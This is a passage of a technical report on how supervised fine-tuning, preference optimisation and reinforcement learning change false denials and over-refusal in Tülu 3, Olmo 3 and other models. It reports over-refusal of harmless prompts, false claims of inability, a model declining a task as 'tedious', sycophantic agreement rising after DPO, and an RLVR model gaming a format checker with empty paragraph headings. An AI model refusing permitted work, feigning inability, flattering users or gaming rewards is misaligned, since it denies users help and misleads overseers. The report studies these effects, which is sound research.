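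Refusals that cited missing context or a knowledge cutoff rarely had a second label, so a search for those should be fairly reliable. But annotators often confused the category for facts absent from the training data with neighbouring categories, because nobody can easily tell what a model's pretraining text included.

The audit can't show what proportion of training answers are refusals, because the researchers searched for refusals instead of taking a random sample. Some public datasets have had their refusals removed, so the proportion probably varies a lot between datasets.

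The audit also produced a classifier that matched the human majority in 52.5% of cases, about the same as the best large language model tested. It costs an estimated half a US cent per thousand refusals, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o. The classifier could help a researcher choose which Tülu 3 answers to read first, but because of its low accuracy, the researcher would need to check its counts by hand.

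### Changing the wording of refusals

The best experimental evidence on the effect of stock phrases comes from *Refuse without Refusal*, a study of over-refusal. The researchers fine-tuned four base models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,024 ordinary Alpaca examples and 256 answers to harmful requests. They kept the requests the same and had a language model rewrite the 256 answers in different ways. They tested each resulting model on two sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, XSTest and OKTest, and two sets of harmful ones, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. A judge model counted partial or overcautious answers to harmless prompts as failures to comply.

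The table shows the share of prompts that Llama 3.1 8B answered after each kind of training. A higher share is better for the two sets of harmless prompts and worse for the two sets of harmful ones.

| Form of the 256 safety answers | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
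| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| One of 15 varied refusal statements, then explanation | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Explanation, then refusal statement | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the refusal statement raised the share of XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 71% for Llama and from 49% to 75% for Mistral 7B. It also made the models somewhat less safe, as the share of MaliciousInstruct requests answered rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. On four tests of attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers, the versions with and without the statement did about equally well.

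The most surprising result is in the second row. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation caused almost as much over-refusal as the real refusal statement, even though the phrase isn't a refusal. This fits the point about first tokens. When all the safety answers start the same way, the model can lower its loss by linking that opening to a few alarming words, and the explanation follows. Varying the refusal statement reduced over-refusal, but less than removing it did.

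The researchers also looked at which words in a prompt most affected the model's first token. Among 79 XSTest prompts, those words were relevant to the meaning of the request in 99% of cases after training on explanations alone. After training with the refusal statement, they were relevant in 9%. In 61% they were risky-sounding words such as "kill", and in the rest they were words with little meaning.

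The researchers also tested whether a model can learn to link refusals to particular words. They trained five versions of the model, each with refusal statements only in answers to requests containing one keyword, about 51 of the 256 requests. They then gave each version 50 harmless prompts for every keyword. Attaching the statement to "shoot" cut the share of "shoot" prompts answered from 88% to 72%, while the other versions stayed at 88% or 90%. Attaching it to "money" cut the share of "money" prompts answered from 60% to 36%, but the share also fell to 42% in the other four versions, so only the last six points, or three prompts out of 50, seem specific to the word. The evidence that a model links a refusal to a single word is therefore good for "shoot" and weak for "money".

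The effect appeared even without any training. The researchers gave the Llama 3.1 8B base model five worked examples, two of them about safety. It answered 52% of XSTest prompts when the safety examples included both a refusal statement and an explanation, and 81% when they included only the explanation.

These are small training runs in which safety answers made up a fifth of the data, compared with at most an eighth in Tülu 3, and the prompts test for misplaced caution. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on claims of inability, though it would be easy to design. Half the models could learn from answers such as "I'm sorry, but I can't read files", and the other half from answers that name what is missing, such as "No file came with this message". If the result carried over, the second group would make fewer false denials when a file is present.

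### Leaving data out and adding contrast examples

Lambert and colleagues tested their safety data by retraining the Tülu 3 8B SFT model without it. The safety average fell from 93.1 to 74.7, and most other scores barely changed. The school maths score, for example, rose from 76.2 to 76.9, and the score for following precise instructions fell from 72.8 to 71.0. The overall average fell by 2.1 points, about 1.5 of which came from the safety score. They concluded that the safety data was largely independent of the rest of the data.

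This shows that the safety data has a large effect on safety behaviour, but a safety average doesn't count false denials. Ordinary benchmarks might also miss them, since few maths or coding problems resemble a request for a photograph. The test also removed the safety datasets together, so it can't show what CoCoNot contributed. Removing only CoCoNot's unsupported requests from the training data would be much more informative.

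Removing WildChat had the opposite effect, raising the average safety score from 93.1 to 95.2. Conversations with real users may make a model slightly more willing to comply, which would be evidence against the idea that WildChat mainly teaches denials. But the difference is small, and Lambert and colleagues report that results varied noticeably with the random seed. At 70B, three runs on the same data had overall averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6.

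Olmo 3's developers ran the reverse experiment, adding up to 100,000 examples of one kind to a base mix of 100,000. In the trials for the Instruct models, adding safety data lowered the instruction-following score from 61.7 to 56.0 and a coding score from 23.2 to 14.0. Some of the additional failures could be refusals of harmless tasks. However, adding instruction-following data lowered the coding score almost as much, to 14.6, so adding any kind of data may have had this effect. In the trials for the Think models, adding safety data raised the instruction-following score from 35.7 to 40.9. Only reading the failed answers would show whether denials contributed to the lower scores.

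A more targeted remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble the refused ones and answer them properly. In the earlier example of 100 requests for pictures, learning to tell photographs from keyboard art could lower the model's average loss by at most 0.33 per request. With equal numbers of each, it could lower the loss by up to 0.69. The extra examples therefore make a blanket denial less accurate and increase how much the model can reduce its loss by learning the difference.

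Lambert and colleagues report that contrastive prompts such as those in CoCoNot helped stop their models from refusing safe requests. They give no figure for the improvement, and the finding concerns over-refusal in general rather than false denials specifically. For false denials, the most useful contrasts would be pairs of similar requests where only one is feasible, such as a request to summarise text pasted into the message and a request to summarise a file that is missing.

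### What a search of the data can establish

Suppose an SFT model falsely says that it can't read a document pasted into the prompt. A researcher can search the SFT data for that denial and its variants, note which datasets they came from, and check whether each one was true in its conversation. The search should also cover prompts that include a document, whatever the answer. If there are 300 such prompts and 12 of their answers are denials, the data mostly teaches the model to read pasted text, and a high denial rate on these prompts would need another explanation.

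Much of this work can be done by hand. Šekrst's figures for OLMo 2 imply roughly 475 uses of "I don't have access" in the whole SFT set, which one person could read in a day or two.

Finding the sentence in the SFT data proves that SFT taught it, but not that those examples caused this particular denial. The base model may already have tended to say the same thing, and thousands of other examples changed the same weights. A phrase search can also miss the real cause, since someone searching for "I can't" wouldn't think to look for answers that begin "Thank you for asking!" To find out whether the 475 examples matter, someone would have to retrain the model without them and count the denials.

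## How preference optimisation and reinforcement learning can raise or lower denials

An SFT example trains the model towards one answer. A preference pair also includes a rejected answer to train away from, so DPO is the first stage in these pipelines that can train directly against a denial. It can also train the model towards a denial if that is the preferred answer.

### The DPO loss

For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *c* and a rejected answer *r*, the objective that Lambert and colleagues give for DPO amounts to minimising

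loss = −log σ(*m*)

*m* = β [log (*P*(*c* | *x*) / *P*₀(*c* | *x*)) − log (*P*(*r* | *x*) / *P*₀(*r* | *x*))]

- *P* is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer.
- *P*₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it stood before DPO, which here is the SFT model.
- Each logarithm measures how far training has moved one answer. It is positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.
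- β sets the scale. With a larger β, a smaller shift in the probabilities is enough to bring the loss down.
- σ(*m*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns the margin *m* into a number between 0 and 1.

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The gradient from each pair is scaled by 1 − σ(*m*), so it shrinks as *m* grows.

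Tülu 3 uses a length-normalised form of DPO, which divides each logarithm by the number of tokens in that answer. Lambert and colleagues adopted it after early trials in which it was the only preference method to improve on the SFT model overall. It also restores the extra weight on short answers that Ai2 had removed from SFT, so each token of a 15-token denial counts 40 times as much as each token of a 600-token attempt.

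The loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. Suppose β is 5, as in Tülu 3, and training has raised the attempt's average by 0.02 and lowered the denial's by 0.10. The margin is 5 × 0.12 = 0.6 and the loss is 0.44. If the attempt's average had fallen by 0.05 and the denial's by 0.17, the margin and the loss would be the same.

Both answers can therefore become less likely, and the lost probability has to go to other answers. These could include a good attempt in different words, but also "I'm unable to" in place of "I can't", or a vague question back to the user. A tester can look for this by scoring the same fixed replies on the SFT and DPO models and checking each probability separately as well as the difference.

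### Counting denials on each side

Whether DPO raises or lowers denials depends first on where they sit in the pairs. Here is an invented set of 1,000:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Pairs | Direct push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Attempt | 12 | Towards denial |
| Attempt | Denial | 40 | Against denial |
| Denial | Denial | 8 | Towards the preferred denial's wording |
| Attempt | Attempt | 940 | None |

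Of the 52 pairs that directly affect denial, 40 push against it and 12 push towards it, so the net direct push is against denial. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs would make the same algorithm push towards denial. A search that ignored the labels would find 68 denials either way, so it couldn't show which way training pushes.

Counting denials separately in the preferred and rejected answers still mixes true denials with false ones. If the 40 rejected denials were false, training on those pairs should help. If they were truthful answers to requests with a missing file, and the preferred answers were made-up summaries, the model would learn to make things up. Its false denial rate might still fall, so the infeasible twins are needed to detect the problem.

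The preference data can also push the model towards denial on some kinds of request and away from it on others, which the total doesn't show. Suppose that ten of the 12 preferred denials answer requests for pictures, but only two of the 40 rejected ones do. Preferred denials then outnumber rejected ones by ten to two on picture requests, but rejected denials outnumber preferred ones by 38 to two on everything else. Because the model generalises between similar prompts, the ten pairs could also affect how it answers requests for keyboard art, even if the data contains no such requests.

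Some preference pairs also matter more than others. If the SFT model would almost never have written a rejected denial, DPO has little to correct. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve, while the quality of the rejected ones may matter less. It cites experiments in which pairing the best answer with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. If so, the 12 preferred denials could have more effect than their number suggests. However, the argument is about the general quality of answers and may not apply to a habit as specific as saying "I can't".

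### The judge behind the Tülu 3 pairs

For most Tülu 3 prompts, Ai2 collected answers from four models drawn at random from a pool. The pool included 22 outside models, ranging from Falcon 7B to GPT-4o. GPT-4o then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen answer with a lower average became the rejected one.

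Under the honesty guidelines, an answer scores 5 if it is correct and confident, 3 if it declines or admits not knowing, and 1 if it is confident but entirely wrong. The ratings below are invented but follow these guidelines.

| Answer to a feasible request | Helpfulness | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good attempt | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| False denial | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
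| Confident attempt with invented facts | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

A false denial ranks below a good attempt but above a bad one, so it should become the preferred answer mainly on tasks where all the other sampled models did badly. This is more likely when the pool includes small or old models.

The denial scores 5 for truthfulness in this example because the judge, GPT-4o, had no good way to detect that it was false. GPT-4o received the request and the answers, but not which model wrote each answer or what tools that model had. A claim such as "I have no way to read attachments" looks like an accurate statement about a chatbot.

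The way Ai2 chose the rejected answer also affects the count. If one of four answers is a denial, it always enters the data as the preferred answer when it gets the top rating, but usually has only a one-in-three chance of entering as the rejected answer when it gets a lower one. The invented 12 and 40 could therefore come from 12 prompts on which a denial won and about 120 on which it lost. Attempts would then have beaten denials by ten to one in the judge's ratings, but by little more than three to one in the training data.

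Pairs that include the SFT model's own answers are probably the best way to remove a denial learned in SFT. If the SFT model says it can't summarise a text and another model summarises it well, DPO trains against the wording the SFT model tends to use. But the set built this way contains 19,444 pairs, about 7% of the 271,409 used for the 8B model. Another set of roughly equal size has little to do with denials. To build it, Ai2 had GPT-4o relax one constraint in an instruction, then used the answer to the easier instruction as the rejected answer to the original.

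Lambert and colleagues also tried adding CoCoNot to the preference data but left it out of the final mix. Some CoCoNot prompts may still be in the mix, because much of it reuses prompts from SFT.

### Pairs from a strong and a weak model in Olmo 3

For the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues made preference pairs without a judge. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer to every prompt, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. They call this delta learning, because the model learns from the difference between the two answers. In a trial on a 7B model, further SFT on the stronger model's answers lowered benchmark scores, but DPO on the pairs raised them. This is some evidence against the idea that the preferred answers matter most.

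The Instruct pairs are more varied. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, list three parts:

- 125,000 delta-learning pairs from the same two Qwen models
- 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, with answers from a pool of 23 open models
- 10,000 pairs based on conversations with several turns.

In the delta-learning pairs, Qwen3-32B's answer is preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's regardless of quality, so a false denial from the larger model would be preferred to a correct answer from the smaller one. The overall effect on false denials depends on how often each model makes them. The smaller model may make more, in which case the pairs would train against them. The smaller model may also be more likely to invent a summary of a missing file, while the larger model says that it has no file. Those pairs would train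 towards statements of inability, and the trained model might then make similar statements when the file is there.

Filtering the preference data could affect whether DPO raises or lowers denials. For the Think pairs, Ettinger and colleagues removed examples in which the preferred answer revealed another model's identity or dealt with an irrelevant topic, but they didn't filter the rejected answers. A sentence like "As a model made by Alibaba, I can't browse the internet" could therefore remain only in the rejected answers, and DPO would make it less likely. It is hard to predict whether the model would learn to avoid the denial or only the company name.

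For the Instruct models, Ai2 also adjusted answer lengths to encourage concise replies. Denials are usually short, so a preference for brevity could make them more likely even if no preference pair contained one.

### When counting gives the wrong answer

The best evidence against relying on counts comes from a different behaviour, sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then changes its answer because the user objects. Blank and colleagues asked each model 1,000 questions and followed them with 11 kinds of objection, such as "Are you sure?" In Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the rate of sycophantic agreement rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

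Yet they found no explicit examples of this behaviour in the preference data. Only 4% of the pairs had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs. A model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time. From these counts, one would have predicted that training on the pairs would reduce agreement with the user.

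The habits of the models that wrote the answers were a much better guide. Qwen3-32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers and compared the results with

ln(*s*(preferred writer) / *s*(rejected writer))

where *s* is a writer's own rate of sycophantic agreement. This ratio accounted for about 76% of the variation between the trained models. Swapping the labels on the Qwen pairs cut the trained model's rate from 35% to 0.6%. Ordinary SFT on the preferred answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so much of the effect came from the contrast between the two writers.

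If denials spread in the same way, a tester could learn more by running the two Qwen models on the test items than by reading the pairs. With hypothetical false denial rates of 2% for Qwen3-32B and 6% for Qwen3-0.6B, the log ratio is ln(2/6) = −1.1, which predicts a fall in false denials. If the rates were swapped, the log ratio would be positive and predict a rise.

Denials may be easier to count than sycophantic agreement, because a denial is visible in a single answer, while sycophantic agreement requires an objection, which almost none of the preference pairs contain. Denials are still worth counting, but a low count wouldn't rule out the preference data as a cause.

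Nobody appears to have published a count of denials in the chosen and rejected responses of the Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 preference pairs, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Šekrst's figure for the phrase "I don't have access" in OLMo 2's preference data comes closest, but an overall frequency doesn't show whether the data favours or discourages denials. All the pairs are public, so a researcher could search the chosen and rejected responses for denials and check by hand which ones are true.

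### How RLVR treats a denial

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and gives a reward only if it is correct, so "I can't solve this problem" and a wrong answer both earn nothing.

How this changes the model depends on the algorithm. Olmo 3 builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of an answer is

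*A* = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model answers a solvable maths problem eight times, with six correct answers, one wrong answer and one denial. The rewards are six 1s and two 0s, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = 0.58. The denial and the wrong answer each have an advantage of −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73.

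Ettinger and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from this formula in their own version, OlmoRL, to avoid giving extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model.

| Eight answers to one problem | Correct answer, GRPO | Denial, GRPO | Correct answer, OlmoRL | Denial, OlmoRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 correct, 1 wrong, 1 denial | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
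| 1 correct, 7 denials | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 8 denials | – | 0 | – | 0 |

If a group of eight answers contains seven denials and one successful attempt, the attempt gets a large positive advantage, so RLVR can weaken even a common denial if the model occasionally tries and succeeds. But if all eight answers are denials, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. OlmoRL discards such groups and samples other prompts to fill the batch. A model that answers a problem with a denial 90% of the time, and otherwise solves it, will produce eight denials in 43% of groups. At 99%, the figure rises to 92%, so the most frequent denials are the hardest for RLVR to remove.

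When a model's answers to a problem are a mixture of denials and wrong answers, they all get zero reward, so the model learns nothing from them. RLVR therefore doesn't discourage denials on problems the model never solves, or encourage them as honest admissions.

Ai2 also removed easy problems before training the 7B Think model. The starting model attempted each problem eight times, and Ai2 dropped any problem it solved more than five times. The model could still get six out of eight on a harder problem later in the run. If the model falsely denied being able to do a few easy problems, this filter would have removed some of the groups of attempts that could have corrected it.

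### Which tasks earn a reward

| | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths prompts | 14,973 | 30,186 | 64,000 |
| Precise instructions | 14,973 | 30,186 | 38,000 |
| Code | none | 23,110 | 20,000 |
| General chat | none | 21,387 | 49,950 |
| Algorithm | PPO | OlmoRL, based on GRPO | OlmoRL, based on GRPO |
| Judge model for chat | No | Yes | Yes |

Tülu 3 uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward instead of comparing a group of answers. PPO makes an answer more likely when its reward is higher than predicted. If the model says it can't solve a problem that it usually solves, the reward is well below the prediction, so that denial becomes less likely, much as in GRPO.

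Tülu 3 gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a denial, but deducts 10 if the answer reaches the length limit before it ends. An attempt therefore has a higher expected reward than a short denial only if it is more likely to be correct than to be cut off. This is almost certainly true of school maths, where the DPO model already scored over 84%. On problems that need very long answers, though, the penalty could give a short denial the higher expected reward.

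For precise instructions, the program checks the form of an answer, not whether it does the task. If a user asks for a three-paragraph summary that avoids a certain word, a three-paragraph explanation of why the model can't summarise texts would pass as long as it also avoided the word. Lambert and colleagues show an experimental RLVR model exploiting this kind of gap. When told to measure a pen and write five paragraphs, it wrote only "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on.

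The same set of examples contains something close to a false denial. Given a prompt to use the word "craspedodromous" 25 times, the model declined because doing so "would be inefficient and tedious". This report labels the answer a deflection because the model gave a reason for not writing the word and did not claim to be unable to. Such an answer would normally fail the check and receive no reward, yet the model still produced it after RLVR on this kind of task.

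Only Olmo 3's RL stage includes scores for general chat. The judge, normally Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off, scores each answer from 0 to 1. In OlmoRL, an answer's advantage is its score minus the mean for its group. If seven attempts score 0.8 and a denial scores 0.2, the denial's advantage is 0.2 − 0.725 = −0.525. If the seven attempts are full of invented facts and score 0.1, the same denial has an advantage of about +0.09. Chat rewards can therefore make denials either more or less likely. The judge may also be no better than GPT-4o at telling whether a claim of inability is true.

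For some chat prompts, the judge compares the model's answer with a reference that Ai2 extracted from the Tülu 3 SFT data. If that reference is a false denial, the model could earn a high score by repeating it. Ai2 dropped prompts if eight trial answers from another model shared, on average, very little or very much wording with the reference. This probably removed some false denials, but not necessarily all.

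### Effects on tasks without a reward

A maths checker grades only maths answers, so training on its rewards could change denials about files, drawings or clocks only as a side effect. There are plausible arguments that these denials would fall, rise or stay the same.

RLVR could lower denials because it usually favours trying. On a maths problem with a checkable answer, even a guess has some chance of a reward, while a denial has none. If the model generalises this to other tasks, it may stop saying that it can't read a pasted document, but it may also stop admitting when no document is there.

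Reinforcement learning can only act on answers that the model gives. If the DPO model almost never denies being able to do maths, few of the sampled answers will be denials, so training will do little to discourage them directly. The model's denials about files might then stay the same or change for unrelated reasons.

Reinforcement learning can also raise denials, because rewarding one task can damage behaviour on another. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on precise instructions, the model got better at following them but worse in a general chat comparison. Training on the full mixture avoided this decline, which they credit to the judge that scored chat responses. Tülu 3's final stage has no such judge. Lambert and colleagues tried adding scores from a model trained on the preference pairs, but the results were noisier, so they used the automatic checks alone.

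Tülu 3 has a different safeguard, a penalty in the reward for moving away from the DPO model. The penalty is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the sampled answers. It applies only to answers to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly protect the model's behaviour when someone asks for a drawing of a cat. Ettinger and colleagues removed this penalty from OlmoRL so that the model could change more freely.

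These arguments can't establish the direction or size of the effect. That requires testing the DPO model and the final model on the same unrewarded tasks. The 70B version of Tülu 3 would be a useful case because its KL divergence on the training prompts stayed well below 1 throughout RLVR, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to a low learning rate. A large change in its false denials would therefore be surprising, and a tester who found one should first check whether the prompt format had changed.

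## What stage-by-stage measurements have found

Researchers have compared training stages on several behaviours related to false denial. Most of their results concern safety refusal or over-refusal, and the rest concern questions that no model could properly answer as asked, where declining is right. None of these results measures the rate of false denials, though some experiments include easy, harmless requests for which a denial would be false.

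### Tülu 3's safety average

Lambert and colleagues give the average score on six safety tests after each stage of Tülu 3's post-training. A higher score is better.

| Size | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | −7.6 |
| 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 | −6.1 |
| 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | −1.0 |

The average fell between SFT and DPO at every size. After RLVR, it fell a little further in the two smaller models and rose by 1.2 points in the largest. The drop after DPO doesn't show that the models became less inclined to refuse or that false denials fell, because a model earns points on these tests both by refusing harmful prompts and by answering harmless ones, such as those in XSTest. It can therefore lose points by refusing too little or too much.

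The 8B model's average score fell by 5.9 points between SFT and DPO, or 35.4 points in total over the six tests. That average could have fallen whether over-refusal increased or decreased. Suppose, for simplicity, that five tests used only harmful prompts and the sixth used only harmless ones. If over-refusal had decreased and the harmless-prompt score had risen by 6 points, the other five scores must have fallen by about 8 points each. If over-refusal had increased and the harmless-prompt score had fallen by 20 points, the other five must have fallen by about 3 points each. Separate scores for the harmless prompts would show which of these happened, but not whether false denials had changed.

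The SFT models may also have scored high partly because they were unusually well prepared for these six tests. Lambert and colleagues trained on prompts closely related to the tests. Before they removed the overlap, one of their training datasets, WildJailbreak, shared material with 8.2% of the WildGuardTest safety test. For most skills, they kept a second set of tests that they didn't look at while developing the models, but they had none for safety. Some of the later fall in scores could be that preparation wearing off.

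Tülu 3's maths scores are slightly more informative about false denials. Denying a solvable problem counts as a wrong answer, so the denial rate can't exceed the error rate. On the school maths test GSM8K, the 8B model got 23.8% of problems wrong after SFT, 15.7% after DPO and 12.4% after RLVR. The 405B model got 6.4%, 5.8% and 4.5% wrong at the same stages. The real denial rates are probably far lower, since most wrong answers are likely to be ordinary mistakes and the eight worked examples in the prompt encourage the model to try. The maximum possible denial rate fell at each stage, but this doesn't show that denials fell. These limits also apply only to school maths.

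All of these figures start with the SFT model, so they don't measure the change from the base model to SFT. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) includes the base model when comparing OLMo 2 1B checkpoints, but it too is about refusals of harmful requests.

### Separate rates for harmful and harmless prompts

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) avoided the problem with Tülu 3's average by reporting two rates. *B* is the share of benign prompts that a model refuses, which measures over-refusal, and *H* is the share of harmful prompts that it refuses. The study used 10,823 benign and 1,254 harmful prompts, all written in Arabic by people.

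For Llama and Qwen, the researchers' "base" models were the released Instruct versions, which had already been through their developers' post-training and so are not base models in this report's sense. The figures below therefore show what happened when the researchers added another round of SFT and then DPO to a finished assistant.

| Model | Rate | Released assistant | After added SFT | After added DPO |
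|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Benign prompts refused (*B*) | 10.6% | 22.0% | 31.3% |
| | Harmful prompts refused (*H*) | 79.6% | 92.8% | 96.2% |
| | Gap in points | 69.0 | 70.8 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Benign prompts refused (*B*) | 9.5% | 22.6% | 17.9% |
| | Harmful prompts refused (*H*) | 71.1% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| | Gap in points | 61.6 | 70.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Benign prompts refused (*B*) | 8.3% | 18.6% | 13.7% |
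| | Harmful prompts refused (*H*) | 69.9% | 92.4% | 89.5% |
| | Gap in points | 61.6 | 73.8 | 75.8 |

SFT more than doubled over-refusal in all three models. DPO then reduced it by about five points in the Qwen models but raised it by another nine in Llama. The researchers used the same kinds of preference data for all three, so the effect of DPO seems to depend heavily on the model it starts from.

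SFT doesn't always increase over-refusal either. Zbib and colleagues also tested two models developed for Arabic. After SFT, the benign refusal rate fell from 19.4% to 16.5% in ALLaM and from 28.8% to 14.0% in Fanar. These two started with the highest rates of the five models, so their rates had more room to fall.

The rise in refusals of harmful prompts after SFT partly results from how the researchers chose the model. They trained many versions on different mixtures of refusals and helpful answers, discarded those that refused fewer than 90% of harmful prompts, and kept the one that refused benign prompts at the lowest rate. A developer with another target would have picked a different version and reported a different change between stages.

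Some of the discarded versions show how quickly SFT can teach a model to refuse everything. When Zbib and colleagues trained Llama only on refusals, its refusal rate on benign prompts rose from 10.4% to 26.5% after five updates and to 100% after ten, which used 320 examples in total. The two Qwen models took longer, but both refused more than 80% of benign prompts after 30 updates.

Including helpful examples in the training data reduced refusals of benign prompts but didn't eliminate them. Qwen 7B refused 18.8% of benign prompts when refusals made up 5% of the data, and 30.6% when they made up 30%. The total amount of training varied between mixtures, so the share of refusals may not explain the whole difference.

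#### Preference pairs that had unexpected effects

The DPO data contained 10,000 harmful prompts, where the preferred answer was always a refusal, and 10,000 benign ones. In the version used for the table, the preferred answer to benign prompts was a helpful one rather than a refusal. Llama still refused more benign prompts after this training than before.

In another version, both answers to each benign prompt were helpful, so half of the pairs trained the model towards refusing and none trained against it. The Qwen models still refused fewer benign prompts than they had after SFT (17.8% for the 3B model and 14.7% for the 7B), and fewer harmful prompts too. Counting refusals in the data would have predicted a rise, so the contents of the pairs predicted the result poorly, as with sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3.

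Two Llama runs with this second version differed much more than any of the stages in the table. The researchers arranged the same data in two different orders, and one model refused 29.5% of benign prompts while the other refused 74.8%. They don't claim that the order caused the difference, because the training program reshuffled the examples and they ran each arrangement only once. Whatever the cause, a gap this large is a reason not to rely on a single DPO run.

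The automatic judge's errors add further uncertainty. In a balanced sample, the judge labelled 16.7% of answers to benign prompts as refusals, while people labelled 23.3% as refusals. That difference is larger than the five-point fall in the Qwen models, and the study doesn't break down the judge's errors by stage.

### Training models to decline unanswerable questions

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) measured a behaviour closer to what the infeasible half of a false denial test covers. The researchers asked three models that accept images 900 questions that the accompanying images couldn't settle. Some assumed things that weren't true of the image, and others depended on missing context. The researchers counted declining to answer as correct.

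They trained each model separately with SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO, starting each time from the same unmodified version. ORPO combines SFT with a preference objective, and SimPO trains on preferences without DPO's frozen reference copy of the model. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each version declined when given no added instruction about refusing.

| Model | Unmodified | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
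|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

These versions were trained separately from the same starting point, which makes the methods easier to compare but doesn't show what DPO would do after SFT. SFT and ORPO greatly increased refusals in every model, while SimPO barely changed them. DPO raised refusals by 54 points in Qwen but by less than 5 in the larger InternVL model.

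A high rate here isn't entirely good, because 305 of the 900 questions were subjective or philosophical, and a user might reasonably want a tentative answer to some of those. Many responses also combined refusal language with an attempted answer. These mixed responses made up 27.9% of the smaller InternVL model's output after SFT, up from 1.8% before training.

The reasons given also changed. Before training, 48 of that model's 125 refusals gave no clear reason, and the other 77 cited a lack of evidence in the image. After SFT, all 789 refusals cited a lack of evidence. A tester who counted only refusals that cited this reason would therefore find a larger increase than one who counted every refusal.

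Suresh and colleagues checked for indiscriminate refusal by asking each trained version to describe each of the 176 images. The models were allowed to do this and could attempt it from the image alone, so an answer such as "I can't see images" would have been a false denial. None of the 12 versions refused any request. Evidently, training a model to decline questions it can't answer doesn't have to make it decline everything.

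The check was easy, though. False denials are most likely on requests that resemble the questions the models had learned to decline, and "Explain what is in the image" doesn't resemble them. A better test would have asked the same question about two images, only one of which contained the answer. A version that refused 1% of the time would also have had about a one in six chance of refusing none of the 176 requests.

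The researchers also gave the models 650 exam questions with images from the MMMU benchmark. No version's accuracy changed by more than about two points, and all the changes were small enough to be chance. Even so, after SFT, Qwen missed 42 questions that it had answered correctly before, and correctly answered 28 that it had missed. Some of the 42 could have been denials, but nobody appears to have counted how many were.

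An instruction in the prompt also changed the apparent effect of training. When Suresh and colleagues told the models to refuse if the image provided too little evidence, the unmodified Qwen model declined 65.0% of the unanswerable questions and the DPO version declined 92.8%. The difference was 28 points, about half of what it was without the instruction.

### When later training makes models object less

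Post-training can also make models worse at pointing out that a request is impossible. In *Wait, that's not an option* (2025), Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with no correct option. One question asked for 0 + 0 and offered only 1 and 4, with an instruction to respond only with A or B. A model succeeded if it pointed out that neither option was correct or gave the right answer anyway.

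The table shows how often models succeeded on simple sums when the prompt contained no warning that the right answer might be missing.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math 7B | 99% | Not tested separately | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | Not tested separately | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80% | Not tested separately | 39% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 92% | 12% | 100% |

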